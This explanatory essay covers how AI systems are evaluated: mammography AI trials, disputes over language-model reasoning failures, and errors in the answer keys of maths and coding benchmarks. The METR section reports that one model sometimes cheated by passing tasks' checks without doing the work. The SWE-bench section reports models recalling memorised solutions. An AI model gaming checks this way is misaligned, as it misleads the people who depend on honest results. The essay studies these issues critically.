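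A high score four years early might mean that the program had found a tiny tumour, or it might reflect some general feature of the breast that makes cancer more likely. It might also be a false alarm in a woman who happened to develop cancer later. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, checked where the programs had placed their marks.

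The study included 281 Norwegian women whose cancers were found by screening and who had attended the two previous rounds. One AI program gave only 43 of them scores in the top 10% at both earlier rounds, and another gave only 47 such scores. Four years before diagnosis, the programs' marks covered the site of the later cancer in 61% and 57% of those cases, respectively. Each program had therefore flagged the right place that early in fewer than one in ten of the 281 women.

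Two radiologists who knew where the cancer would appear then looked at the correctly marked images from four years before. They classified 89% as normal or as showing only non-specific signs that would probably not have justified a recall. The marks were not mistakes, since a cancer did appear there, but in most cases the radiologists who first read the images had not overlooked a visible tumour either. Even when an early mark is correct, a doctor can't tell from it what to do, because about 93% of examinations with scores in the top 10% are not cancer cases.

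The programs' genuine false alarms follow a recognisable pattern. In a companion study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 examinations that both programs had put in the top 5% but that were not followed by cancer within six years. About 70% of the marks were on calcifications, small deposits of calcium, with no other abnormality. None were on a spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from it, which was the most common sign in a comparison group of 120 cancers.

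The radiologists had earlier mammograms for half of the 120 false alarms, and rated 93% of those as clearly negative. Without earlier images, they rated only 58% as negative. A deposit that has not changed for years is probably harmless, but a program that analyzes one examination at a time can't compare it with earlier images. The radiologists knew that no cancer had developed, so they were probably more confident than they would have been in practice. Still, people can predict some of the system's errors here because they have information it lacks.

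### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested what happens when radiologists act on a program's advice, which retrospective studies can't show. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists viewed after reading the images themselves.

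*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) used pathology reports as the ground truth. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a 29% increase. False positives were almost the same, at 772 and 765, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The trial tested radiologists working with the program, not the program alone. The program gave 655 women an extra-high score, and the radiologists had instructions to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39%. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should have the final say, but the low recall rate alone can't show that the radiologists were right about the other 400 or so. That depends on what happened to those women afterwards.

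*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be a large reduction or a modest increase. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that halving the reading work was acceptably safe, but doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

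Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports smaller gains in detection from two other prospective studies, 4% in ScreenTrustCAD, where AI replaced one of two radiologists, and 13.8% in a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each examination. The review advises against averaging the three results because the trials addressed different questions.

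### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. The pathologist is right that it is cancer, but treating it does only harm. Recalling the woman was therefore a success if the goal is to find cancers, but a real error if the goal is to prevent illness and death, although nobody could have known that when she was recalled.

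The interval cancers give a rough idea of how urgent MASAI's 76 extra cancers were. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference of 11. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms within two years, the difference would have been about 76. Chance aside, the other 65 or so would have been found at the next screening or later, or never.

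The rise in sensitivity doesn't settle this either. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 338 of 431, or 78.4%. Most of the reported improvement would have appeared with no benefit to the women.

Some of the trial's results are encouraging. It found no increase in the lowest-grade form of ductal carcinoma in situ, cancer still confined to the milk ducts, which is the form most associated with overdiagnosis. Screening with AI found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. An expert panel concludes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But slow-growing cancers also tend to be small and confined to the breast when screening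 finds them, and 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Probably only some of the extra detection helped, and MASAI's results do not yet show how much.

If doctors keep screening both groups in the same way, the number of cancers found in the control group should gradually catch up, as cancers like those the AI found early are detected there too. Any excess that remains after many years would be overdiagnosis.

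### When the decision changes the outcome

Overdiagnosis is hard to measure because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find. Let *Y*₁ be 1 if a woman would die of breast cancer after a recall and 0 otherwise, and let *Y*₀ be the same for the case in which nobody recalls her. The benefit of recalling a group of women is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_0] - \mathbb{E}[Y_1]$$

but each woman reveals only one of the two values. If a treated woman is healthy ten years later, the treatment may have saved her or the cancer may have been harmless. A missed cancer can eventually show itself, but an unnecessary treatment never does. Doctors who learn only from their own patients will therefore see more evidence of having done too little than of having done too much.

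Acting on a score can also make an accurate program look wrong. Suppose it correctly gives 1,000 women a 10% risk of cancer, and their doctors prescribe a preventive drug that halves the risk. Only 50 develop cancer, so the program seems to have overestimated the risk twofold. If the doctors order extra scans instead, the program can look better than it is, because the scans find slow-growing tumours that would have gone unnoticed if the women had been given low scores.

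Gjesvik and colleagues avoided both problems because nobody had seen the scores when doctors made their decisions. Hospitals can do the same with a new program by recording its scores without showing them to anyone, although they may be reluctant to withhold a very high one. This method tests the program's predictions, but it can't show whether acting on them helps. That requires a randomised trial, which measures the average benefit for a group but doesn't identify which women benefited. A trial could save effort by randomising only the disputed cases, for example by offering further imaging to a random half of the women whom the program flags and the radiologists would dismiss.

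Rare outcomes require very large trials. If AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, as MASAI's estimate suggests, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Deaths are rarer still. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* gives the official estimate that about 2.1 million screenings a year in the United Kingdom prevent around 1,300 deaths, or one death per 1,600 screenings. If AI increased this benefit by a tenth, it would prevent one more death per 16,000 screenings or so.

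Trial results also arrive late. MASAI began in 2021 and its interval-cancer result was published in January 2026, by which time researchers were already testing a newer version of what appears to be the same program. Developers can use earlier signs, such as biopsy results, to decide whether a new version is worth trying, but they can't assume that detecting more cancers will mean fewer deaths.

A much larger trial is under way in England. In *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, NHS England announced in November 2026 that nearly 700,000 women would take part over three years at 30 sites. The trial will test whether one specialist using AI can replace two specialists in reading most images. England screens women every three years, so interval cancers have more time to appear than in Sweden. The trial should therefore estimate AI's effect on these cancers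 more precisely than MASAI could, but the last women to join will not be due for their next screening until about 2032.

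## Language models that fail easy tasks: lack of ability or unfair test

It can take years to learn whether a decision about a mammogram was wrong, but a language model's mistakes are often obvious because models sometimes fail at things most adults can do. A model that writes working software may get a simple sum wrong if the question is oddly phrased. Everyone agrees that the answer is wrong, but some people conclude that the model lacks an ability it seemed to have, and others that the test was unfair.

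### Competence and performance

Both sides rely on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language, which in Chomsky's view consists of unconscious rules. Performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Most English speakers understand "the cat the dog chased ran away". The same rule allows "the mouse the cat the dog chased ate was grey", but most people lose track halfway through because they run out of short-term memory, even though they know the rule.

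In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons between people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate it without requiring a machine to know anything in the human sense. They define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

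A student can do well on an exam without competence by copying the answers, or fail despite being competent because of panic. Psychologists who study people guard against being misled by either result. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who study language models nearly always guard only against misleading successes, probably because they want to avoid anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with human qualities on thin evidence. Some linguists have gone further and used the distinction between performance and competence to dismiss language models as mere imitations of how people talk. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, calls this premature, because experiments suggest that the models learn the layered structure of sentences.

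The phrase "under ideal conditions" lets a model's defender excuse any failure by calling the conditions less than ideal. The excuse is credible only if someone changes the blamed condition and the failure goes away.

### Test conditions that hide an ability

Anthropocentric bias is concluding that a system lacks an ability because it doesn't have the human form of that ability or because it fails under unfair conditions. Millière and Rathkopf call the second mistake auxiliary oversight, the assumption that failing a test of an ability always shows that the ability is missing.

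Their clearest example is a study of grammar by Hu and Frank. One way to test a model's grammar is to show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better English. Another is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The two methods gave different results, and the models often did better on the second. The first method requires the model to report on grammar, which is a separate skill from following it. Many people speak grammatically but would struggle to say which words agree with which.

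A comparison with people can also be unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

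Models can also fail because they have too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built one that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user allows before it answers. They asked it to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Similarly, Leela Chess Zero corrected most of its endgame mistakes when Haque let it search more.

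Interference inside the network can also hide an ability. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on a type of addition and found that it had developed a general method while still giving wrong answers to new sums. The answers it had memorised earlier interfered with this method, and its score on new sums rose once further training removed them.

The same reasoning can also confirm that a weakness is real. If KataGo lost its rings of stones only because it had too little time to search, ten million visits per move should have fixed the problem, but the adversary still won 72% of the games.

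### Methods unlike ours

Millière and Rathkopf also describe a second form of bias, mechanistic chauvinism, which is the assumption that a system that solves a problem differently from people hasn't really solved it, however well it does. They contrast two machines that add. One has memorised a huge table of sums and fails on any sum outside it. The other has learned a method that works for all numbers but isn't the one taught in schools. The second machine can add, even though its method is unfamiliar.

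We can test whether a machine is using a table of sums without looking inside it. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. If the machine was trained on the sums of a million pairs and gets nearly all of the others right, it is not using a table.

An unfamiliar method should be judged by whether it generalises, and earlier examples differ. AlphaGo's move 37 was sound, though it came from judgments no professional shared. KataGo's way of counting liberties also seems to differ from the human way, but it fails on groups of stones that form a ring. People can't guess from their own experience where an unfamiliar method will fail, which is a reason to test it on unusual cases.

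The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls a related bias anthropofabulation. It means defining an ability in human terms while overestimating how well humans do. The machine is then compared with an idealised person who never gets bored or miscopies a number. A fair comparison would give real people the same test, but researchers often skip this because the task looks too easy to need checking.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

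These questions came up in a public dispute in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, had tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the second, the player swaps two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping them, and in the third, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In the last, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

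Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used less text. The reasoning models were ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Apple concluded that the models "fail to use explicit algorithms". The models also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard, "despite having an adequate token budget", in a phrase of the researchers' that PPC Land's *Apple study exposes fundamental limits in AI reasoning models through puzzle tests* quotes. (The budget is a limit on how many tokens a model may write.)

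The paper drew wide attention in an industry that had high hopes for such models, and Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) counted several rebuttals within days. The most quoted was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who thanks the AI model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing". It argues that the answers became too long for the models to write, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

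The objection that some of the puzzles were unsolvable is correct. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), River Crossing with *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people has a solution only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat for three can therefore take five pairs across but not six. Apple's test included puzzles beyond this limit, and a model's failure on those is not evidence about its abilities. The objection doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size.

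**Length.** To move *N* disks, a player moves the top *N* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, and the shortest solution has

$$L(N) = 2^N - 1$$

moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. By contrast, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves for the checkers, which is only 120 for ten of each colour.

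Whether the answers were too long depends on how a model has to write them. If each move takes about ten tokens, a single list of the moves for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room. If the model had to repeat all the moves so far after each new one, ten disks would take about 5.2 million tokens, which makes the task impossible, and even seven disks would take about 81,000.

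*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens to check whether token limits explained the failures. No model's answer reached the limit, so the paper concludes that token constraints were not the main obstacle. This is good evidence against the claim that the limit cut the answers off, but weaker evidence against the idea that the models avoid very long answers, because a model that stops early would not reach the limit either.

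The shorter answers to hard puzzles can therefore be interpreted in several ways, and their length can't show which interpretation is right. Shojaee and colleagues treat them as a drop in reasoning effort. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggests that the models in some way detect that they cannot finish, and the comment suggests that they detect their own length limits.

### How a small error rate becomes a collapse

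*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* links failure on longer solutions to compounding errors. A simple version of this explanation shows that a sudden collapse in accuracy need not mean much. Suppose a model has the same high probability of making each move correctly at any puzzle size, and never corrects a mistake. The table gives its chance of a perfect solution.

| Disks | Moves | One slip per 1,000 moves | One slip per 2,000 moves |
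|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 60% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 13% |

In the third column, success falls from 77% to 2% over four extra disks, although the model's accuracy on each move stays the same. Halving the error rate only delays the collapse by one disk. So a sharp fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model has reached a limit in its reasoning. A constant error rate can't explain everything Apple found, though, since it wouldn't make the answers shorter.

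Buckner's point applies here as well, since few people could write out 1,023 moves without a slip, even if they understood the method. The comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, so that a test can separate understanding a method from carrying it out. For example, a model could write a short program that prints the moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a correct program might show only that the model had seen one before.

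Shojaee and colleagues showed that the models of early 2025 couldn't be relied on to carry out long procedures, which matters to anyone who needs a thousand correct steps in a row. But their puzzle results aren't enough to conclude that the models could not reason, so the paper's title overstates the findings.

These models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, are now obsolete, and scores on other puzzles have risen fast. In March 2026 the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best model scored about 0.5%. In September ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% under its standard conditions. The model scored 99.9% the same day under conditions that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare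 models, but the higher one is better evidence of what the model can do with help.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, argues that test scores usually overstate rather than understate what AI models can do. She makes this case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture at a large machine-learning conference. A model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training data, or it may pick up an accidental cue that gives away the answer. A test designed for people may also rest on assumptions that don't hold for a machine. For example, someone who passes a medical exam has probably learned some medicine, but a model may have other ways to pass.

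She recommends the methods of psychologists who study animals and infants, who can't ask their subjects to explain themselves either. Her main example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A panel of experts judged his abilities genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw a small change in the questioner's expression, and asking him more sums in the same way would not have revealed this because he got them right.

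Mitchell's group applied the idea to ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. They also asked the solvers to state the rule. When the grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models, which included OpenAI's o3. In one case, o3 gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid.

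If a person and a model each solved 80 puzzles out of 100, the person would have found the intended rule in about 72 and the model in about 56. The difference is real, but not all of the model's other 24 solutions count against it. Some of its unintended rules fitted every example, so those puzzles had more than one reasonable answer. The models also received the colours as numbers, which let them use arithmetic patterns that people looking at colours could not see. Mitchell's conclusion is still sound, because a rule about those numbers is unlikely to carry over to a new situation.

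She accepts that scores can also understate ability. When her group gave the models the puzzles as images, the models did badly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then misjudged the size of the grid.

### A dispute about analogies

In 2023 Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, an early language model, matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy. In a typical puzzle, *abc* changes to *abd* and the solver has to change *pqrs* in the same way. The usual answer is *pqrt*. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then tested the two positions directly by giving people and GPT models the same sort of puzzle with a made-up alphabet, in which the letters were reordered or replaced with symbols. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse.

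Webb and colleagues replied that an unfamiliar alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a counting program. Counting is a separate skill from analogy, so on this view the test was unfair. Millière and Rathkopf find the reply plausible. They suggest that counting is also a burden for people, but a smaller one, because people can look back at the alphabet on the page.

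The reply covers only part of the evidence. Lewis and Mitchell also changed the wording of analogies between stories and the layout of number puzzles, and in most cases the models' performance again fell more than people's did. Trouble counting letters can't explain a drop on stories. Most likely, these models could draw analogies, but less generally than the first scores suggested.

Such disputes take time to settle. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants seemed to prefer a puppet that helped another up a hill. In 2012 other researchers found that the infants may have just liked seeing the climbing puppet bounce at the top. The first team replied in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no preference. Infants did not change in those 17 years, but developers usually replace a language model before the second round of such an argument.

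### Additions disguised as sentences

Some researchers draw a much stronger conclusion from simple failures than Mitchell does. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, gave four models additions of three to five digits in a code that changed from question to question. Each prompt listed which word stood for which digit or sign, then gave the sum in code. In one prompt, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The right answer is 40,896, in digits or in code, and a model that answers "Paris" has treated the coded sum as an ordinary question.

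Each level of disguise had five sums, and each model tried each sum ten times. The table shows how often the models gave the right total.

| Code | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| An ordinary statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
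| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The models rarely answered "Paris" or its equivalent. More often they recognised the sum but got it wrong, and they made this error more often as the disguise became more distracting. De Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models cannot genuinely reason and only copy steps seen in training.

The experiment shows that irrelevant meaning can interfere with a trivial task, which would worry anyone who relied on GPT-4o or R1 for figures embedded in text. The conclusion about all language models doesn't follow, because a failure inherent to such models should have affected o1 too, and o1 was almost immune. The experiment also didn't test people, and irrelevant meaning interferes with human thinking as well. For example, people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in green. GPT-4o and R1 also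 have identical scores in four of the five rows, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel take a position between these camps in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They reject the idea that all intelligent beings fit on one scale, with simple programs at the bottom, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to weigh them against one another.

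Suppose one system scores 95 at language and 20 at understanding everyday scenes, and another scores 60 at both. The second system ranks higher if the two skills count equally (60 to 57.5), but the first ranks higher if language counts for 60% of the total (65 to 60). The ranking depends on the weights, and the evidence can't determine which weights are right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one domain. The Go program KataGo, for example, outplays professionals and then gives away a ring of stones. One bizarre failure or one excellent score, such as on an IQ test, is therefore not enough to show whether a system has general ability.

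They support this with the example of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A change too small for people to see can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see, although critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the classifiers never understood the objects. Optical illusions also lead humans to make ridiculous mistakes, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

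Failing an easy task looks damning because people's abilities tend to go together. An adult who can't add two-digit numbers almost certainly can't do calculus. *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about errors. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge and often know it, whereas a language model's mistakes seem to come at random and with full confidence. Inferring other failures from one failure, which is reasonable with people, is therefore unreliable with language models.

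The errors are probably less random than they look. Mitchell cites a study that found GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words than on equivalent tasks with likelier answers. Leela's endgame errors also clustered in rare kinds of position. In both cases the errors followed patterns in the training data rather than the topics by which people sort knowledge.

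The weakness of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position is that people could excuse any failure as "strange." They guard against this by limiting the claim to failures on a single task or a small range of tasks, so a long list of failures on different tasks would still count against a model. Their argument is also about whether a model has general intelligence, a question most users don't need to settle. An accountant who wants to know whether a model can add up figures in a contract should care a good deal about De Leeuw's results, whatever else the model can do.

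### Whether beliefs about AI colour the marks

If people's expectations affect how they judge a machine's work, some apparent errors come from the observer. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, looked for this effect among Chinese students. Each student read two short texts on the same subject and marked the logical argument of each out of five. The first was by Wenxin Yiyan, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, and the second by a student. The texts were not labelled, but about 90% of the readers correctly guessed which one the model had written.

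In the first part of the study, 80 students attended a lecture on logical argument before marking, and gave the AI's text 3.46 on average and the student's 3.78. Another 49 students had no lecture and gave 3.56 and 4.20. The lecture lowered the marks for the student's text and left those for the AI's almost unchanged. In the second part, 204 volunteers marked the same two texts and then rated 23 statements about AI writing. Half of them preferred the student's text and about a third the AI's. Of the five attitudes the questionnaire covered, beliefs about AI's logic had the strongest link to the difference in marks.

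The students' comments are more informative than the averages. The AI's text was well organised but cited studies that don't exist, and the human text was lively but poorly argued. Readers who preferred the human text tended to overlook its gaps in logic, and those who preferred the AI's text accepted its invented studies as evidence.

It is still weak evidence that beliefs cause the marks. The study used only one pair of texts. The volunteers also appear to have stated their beliefs after reading, so disliking the AI's text may have lowered their opinion of AI. Cun and colleagues left out the readers who guessed wrongly, who would have made a useful comparison. Their table of averages, as printed, even shows that readers who preferred the AI's text had a lower opinion of AI's logic, although the two columns may be swapped. The ethics statement names universities in Britain and refers to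 a "writer study" that is not in the paper, which gives some reason to doubt the paper's reliability. A better experiment would give everyone the same text and tell a random half that an AI wrote it, so that any difference in the marks would come from the label.

### One model with three time horizons

A tester has to decide what counts as success. METR, an American research organisation, measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by passing a task's checks without doing the work as intended. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

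An invented example shows how one set of results can give such different answers. Suppose a model tries 100 tasks of 50 hours each, completes 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (40 out of 80) if the cheating attempts are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If the success rate falls by five points each time the task length doubles, a gap of ten points equals two doublings. The time horizon is then 12.5, 50 or 200 hours.

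The lowest figure is the most useful to someone who wants the work done, since a real error depends on the goal of the people who set the task and not on whether the checks pass. It may understate the model's competence, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That is probably too generous if it cheats mostly when a task is hard. If so, its time horizon for honest work lies somewhere between 11.3 and 71 hours. The highest figure mixes skill at the tasks with skill at finding loopholes. (Faulty checks can also reject correct work, which distorts a score in the other direction.)

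METR considered none of the three figures robust. It had said in May that its current set of tasks gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and only the lowest figure is below that.

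## Mathematics and code: wrong answer keys and machine-checked proofs

Faulty tests can also mark correct work as wrong. In 2026 auditors found this fault in a large share of the questions on three leading tests of AI in mathematics and programming, although experts had already reviewed every question on two of the tests.

### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A program compares the solver's answer with the recorded one, so if the recorded answer is wrong, a correct solution scores zero. Expert mathematicians review each problem, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correcting.

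That estimate was much too low. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. The earlier reviewers probably missed so many because solving such a problem from scratch takes hours or days, and a reviewer who reads the author's solution instead is likely to make the same mistakes. Even the first public example problem contained a nonsensical formula, as the problem's author admitted in a discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

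The better the solver, the more misleading a faulty key becomes. Suppose that every error made the recorded answer wrong and that easy and hard problems had equal shares of errors. Let *a* be the share of problems the solver gets right and *k* the share with a wrong key. The solver scores *a*(1 − *k*), and the share of its apparent failures that are really the key's fault is

$$\frac{ak}{1-a+ak}$$

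The table uses *k* = 42%.

| Problems solved correctly | Score | Apparent failures that are the key's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% | 30% |
| 90% | 52% | 79% |
| 100% | 58% | 100% |

The same thing happens to an expert who reviews a system as it improves, and the expert's objections are wrong more and more often. The faulty key lowers every solver's score in the same proportion, so it should not change the ranking. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction and rankings stayed broadly similar.

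### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. Each describes a problem in an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether a model's change to the code fixes it. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

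In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of solving the problem. One set of tests fails any solution that lacks a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked for something the description left out. One task's description mentions a single bug, but its tests cover two more that the project's programmers had fixed at the same time.

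The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole set, and the unaudited tasks may include more. If no solver can honestly pass these 82, the highest honest score is 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so most of their remaining failures would then be due to faulty tests and would not show that the models couldn't fix ordinary bugs.

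GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's history. Passing such a task is therefore a sign that the model has seen the answer. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the solutions or descriptions.

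OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers separately examined each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Because the engineers found more broken tasks than the agent-assisted review did, the review's count can't be explained simply by AI agents wrongly attributing models' failures to faulty tasks.

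*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of roughly 30%, which also includes tasks with tests so lax that incomplete work can pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lax tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that another organisation had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. A score on such a benchmark can be too low or too high, so it isn't a reliable minimum for a model's ability.

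Epoch AI has since tried a test with no answer key. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of open problems for which a program checks each proposed solution and a mathematician then confirms it. This method suits problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as factoring a large number.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant can check a solution to any problem that people can state formally. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, such as Lean's, and helper programs can fill in routine steps. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the software then passes an explicit proof to a small trusted program, the kernel. The kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, and rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't.

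Checking a proof with the kernel does not require understanding the idea behind it. A proof by a system far better at mathematics than any human gets the same check as a student's exercise. The system can also make thousands of wrong attempts without misleading anyone, as long as people rely only on the one that passes.

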